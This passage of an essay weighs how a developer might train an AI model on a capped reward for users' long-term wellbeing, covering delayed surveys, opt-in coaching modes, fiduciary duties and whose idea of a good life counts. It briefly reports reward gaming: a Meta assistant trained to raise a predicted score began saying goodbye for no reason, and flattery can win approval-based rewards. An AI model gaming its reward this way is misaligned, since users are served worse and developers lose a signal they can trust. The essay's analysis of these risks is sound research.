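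A delayed survey comes closer. The developer could ask users three months later how they were, whether they had made progress on their goal, and whether they were glad the assistant had brought it up. The results from Kirk and colleagues are a good argument for waiting, since the warmer models looked better after each conversation but not after a month. A delayed survey still has several gaps:

- **Missing answers.** Most people in Koko's trial didn't answer a question that came just hours after the conversation. Even fewer might answer after three months.
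- **Wrong answers.** People may claim progress they haven't made, as many smokers did in the txt2stop trial.
- **Other people.** A man may feel better because he talks to an assistant every evening, while his wife feels shut out. The survey goes only to him.

Waiting for results also slows training. Han and colleagues needed one or two days for each round of training. If a developer had to wait three months for results before each new round, ten rounds would take two and a half years.

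The developer could speed this up by training a model to predict the later survey answers from the conversation, as Meta did with hearts. Meta's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten versions of its assistant. But none of those versions had been trained to raise the prediction, and a version that was trained to do so began saying goodbye for no reason. Han and colleagues also caution that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the assistant, can be much harder to predict. The developer would have to keep checking predictions against real surveys and stop training when the two diverged.

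Laukkonen and colleagues suggest other early signs of lasting benefit, such as whether users feel more capable and can do more without the assistant. These seem like better signs than whether users enjoyed the conversation, but they are still guesses until someone shows that they predict how users are doing months later.

### Keeping it in a separate mode

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to switch it on and could choose the assistant's role: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and the user could always overrule it.

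This has clear advantages over changing the default assistant. Users would know what they had agreed to, and people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet would not get comments about their drinking. Some critics would go further and leave such help to purpose-built apps like Mindsurf, whose makers can restrict the subject and add suitable safeguards. Any failure would affect only people who had chosen the product.

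Both options are weak because the man with the CV may never switch on the mode or download the app. Uptake affected the estimates of forgone benefit more than any other input did. As a compromise, the default assistant could use its single offer to tell him about the coaching mode. The new objective would apply only after he turned that mode on.

I would start with people who have chosen coaching. They are easier to survey and have agreed to be challenged, so mistakes in the objective are more likely to be noticed before they affect everyone else.

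### Who decides what a good life is

Some critics distrust any company's view of what makes life go well, and the theories that Laukkonen and colleagues summarise give them reason to. Take the man's evening drink:

- If wellbeing is pleasure, the drink counts in favour of his life, at least until the hangover.
- If it is getting what he wants, the answer depends on whether he wants the drink tonight more than he wants to be someone who drinks less.
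- If some things are good for people whatever they want, his health may matter even if he disagrees.
- If it means developing virtues, learning self-control could be worth some unhappiness.

A survey about mood is closest to the first theory, and one about progress toward goals is closest to the second. Any developer who chooses a survey therefore favors a theory, even if the engineer who wrote the survey never thought about philosophy.

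One response is to ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less bias on several measures and performed just as well on other tests. But agreement on general principles doesn't settle whether an assistant should mention a particular man's drinking.

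*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put a client's interests first. The company could still want people to use its product often, but that aim would come second to users' interests. The proposal describes the fiduciary as an advisor who respects the user's choices, not as a moral authority.

Counting only goals the user has chosen answers much of this objection, because the company no longer decides that he should drink less. But the company still decides which goals to offer, how to word the offers and what counts as progress. It could publish all three and let users remove goals or turn off the whole feature.

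A company that requires its assistant only to avoid harm has also made a choice about values, so its policy isn't neutral. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that safety rules contain value judgments that people tend to overlook. An assistant that never mentions the man's drinking reflects a view, which many people would defend, that his privacy matters more than the chance to help him.

### Is the cap too timid?

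Others will object that a cap removes the incentive to seek the largest benefits. Women with moderate distress gained 0.42 SD from being offered the Mindsurf course. If the cap is 0.10 SD, an assistant gets the same score for finding a course that produces a gain of 0.10 SD as for finding one that produces 0.42. A developer that took its duty to users seriously might want the assistant to find the better course.

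The cap is less restrictive than this suggests, because it applies only to benefit outside the task. Once the man accepts a course on drinking less, running the course well is the task, and T rewards it without a cap. The developer then has to judge the course by something better than the man's approval, or the problem of flattery returns.

The cap could also be higher where results are hard to fake. For example, a developer could set a higher cap for helping users quit smoking, as measured by a saliva test, than for making them happier, as measured by a mood survey. Smokers can still pass the test by stopping for a few days, so the reward for quitting would still need a cap. The developer could start with low caps and raise each one only after results measured later had held up under the current cap.

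### Whether anyone has tried it

No developer appears to have published an account of training a deployed assistant with a capped reward for user benefit. Meta's experiment is the nearest case described here. It involved real users and balanced several rewards, but it rewarded approval, had no cap and didn't ask people to choose goals. OpenAI says it aims to optimise for user benefit, but it hasn't said that it trains on a measure like B. A company may have tried something similar without publishing it.

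A developer could run a first test without any training. It could recruit users who want help with a goal, write instructions for each of the three policies in the example, and randomly assign users to them. It would survey everyone immediately and again after three months, and check a sample of the answers against evidence other than self-report. If pressing raised the early scores but not the later ones, the early survey would be unsafe to train on, with or without a cap.
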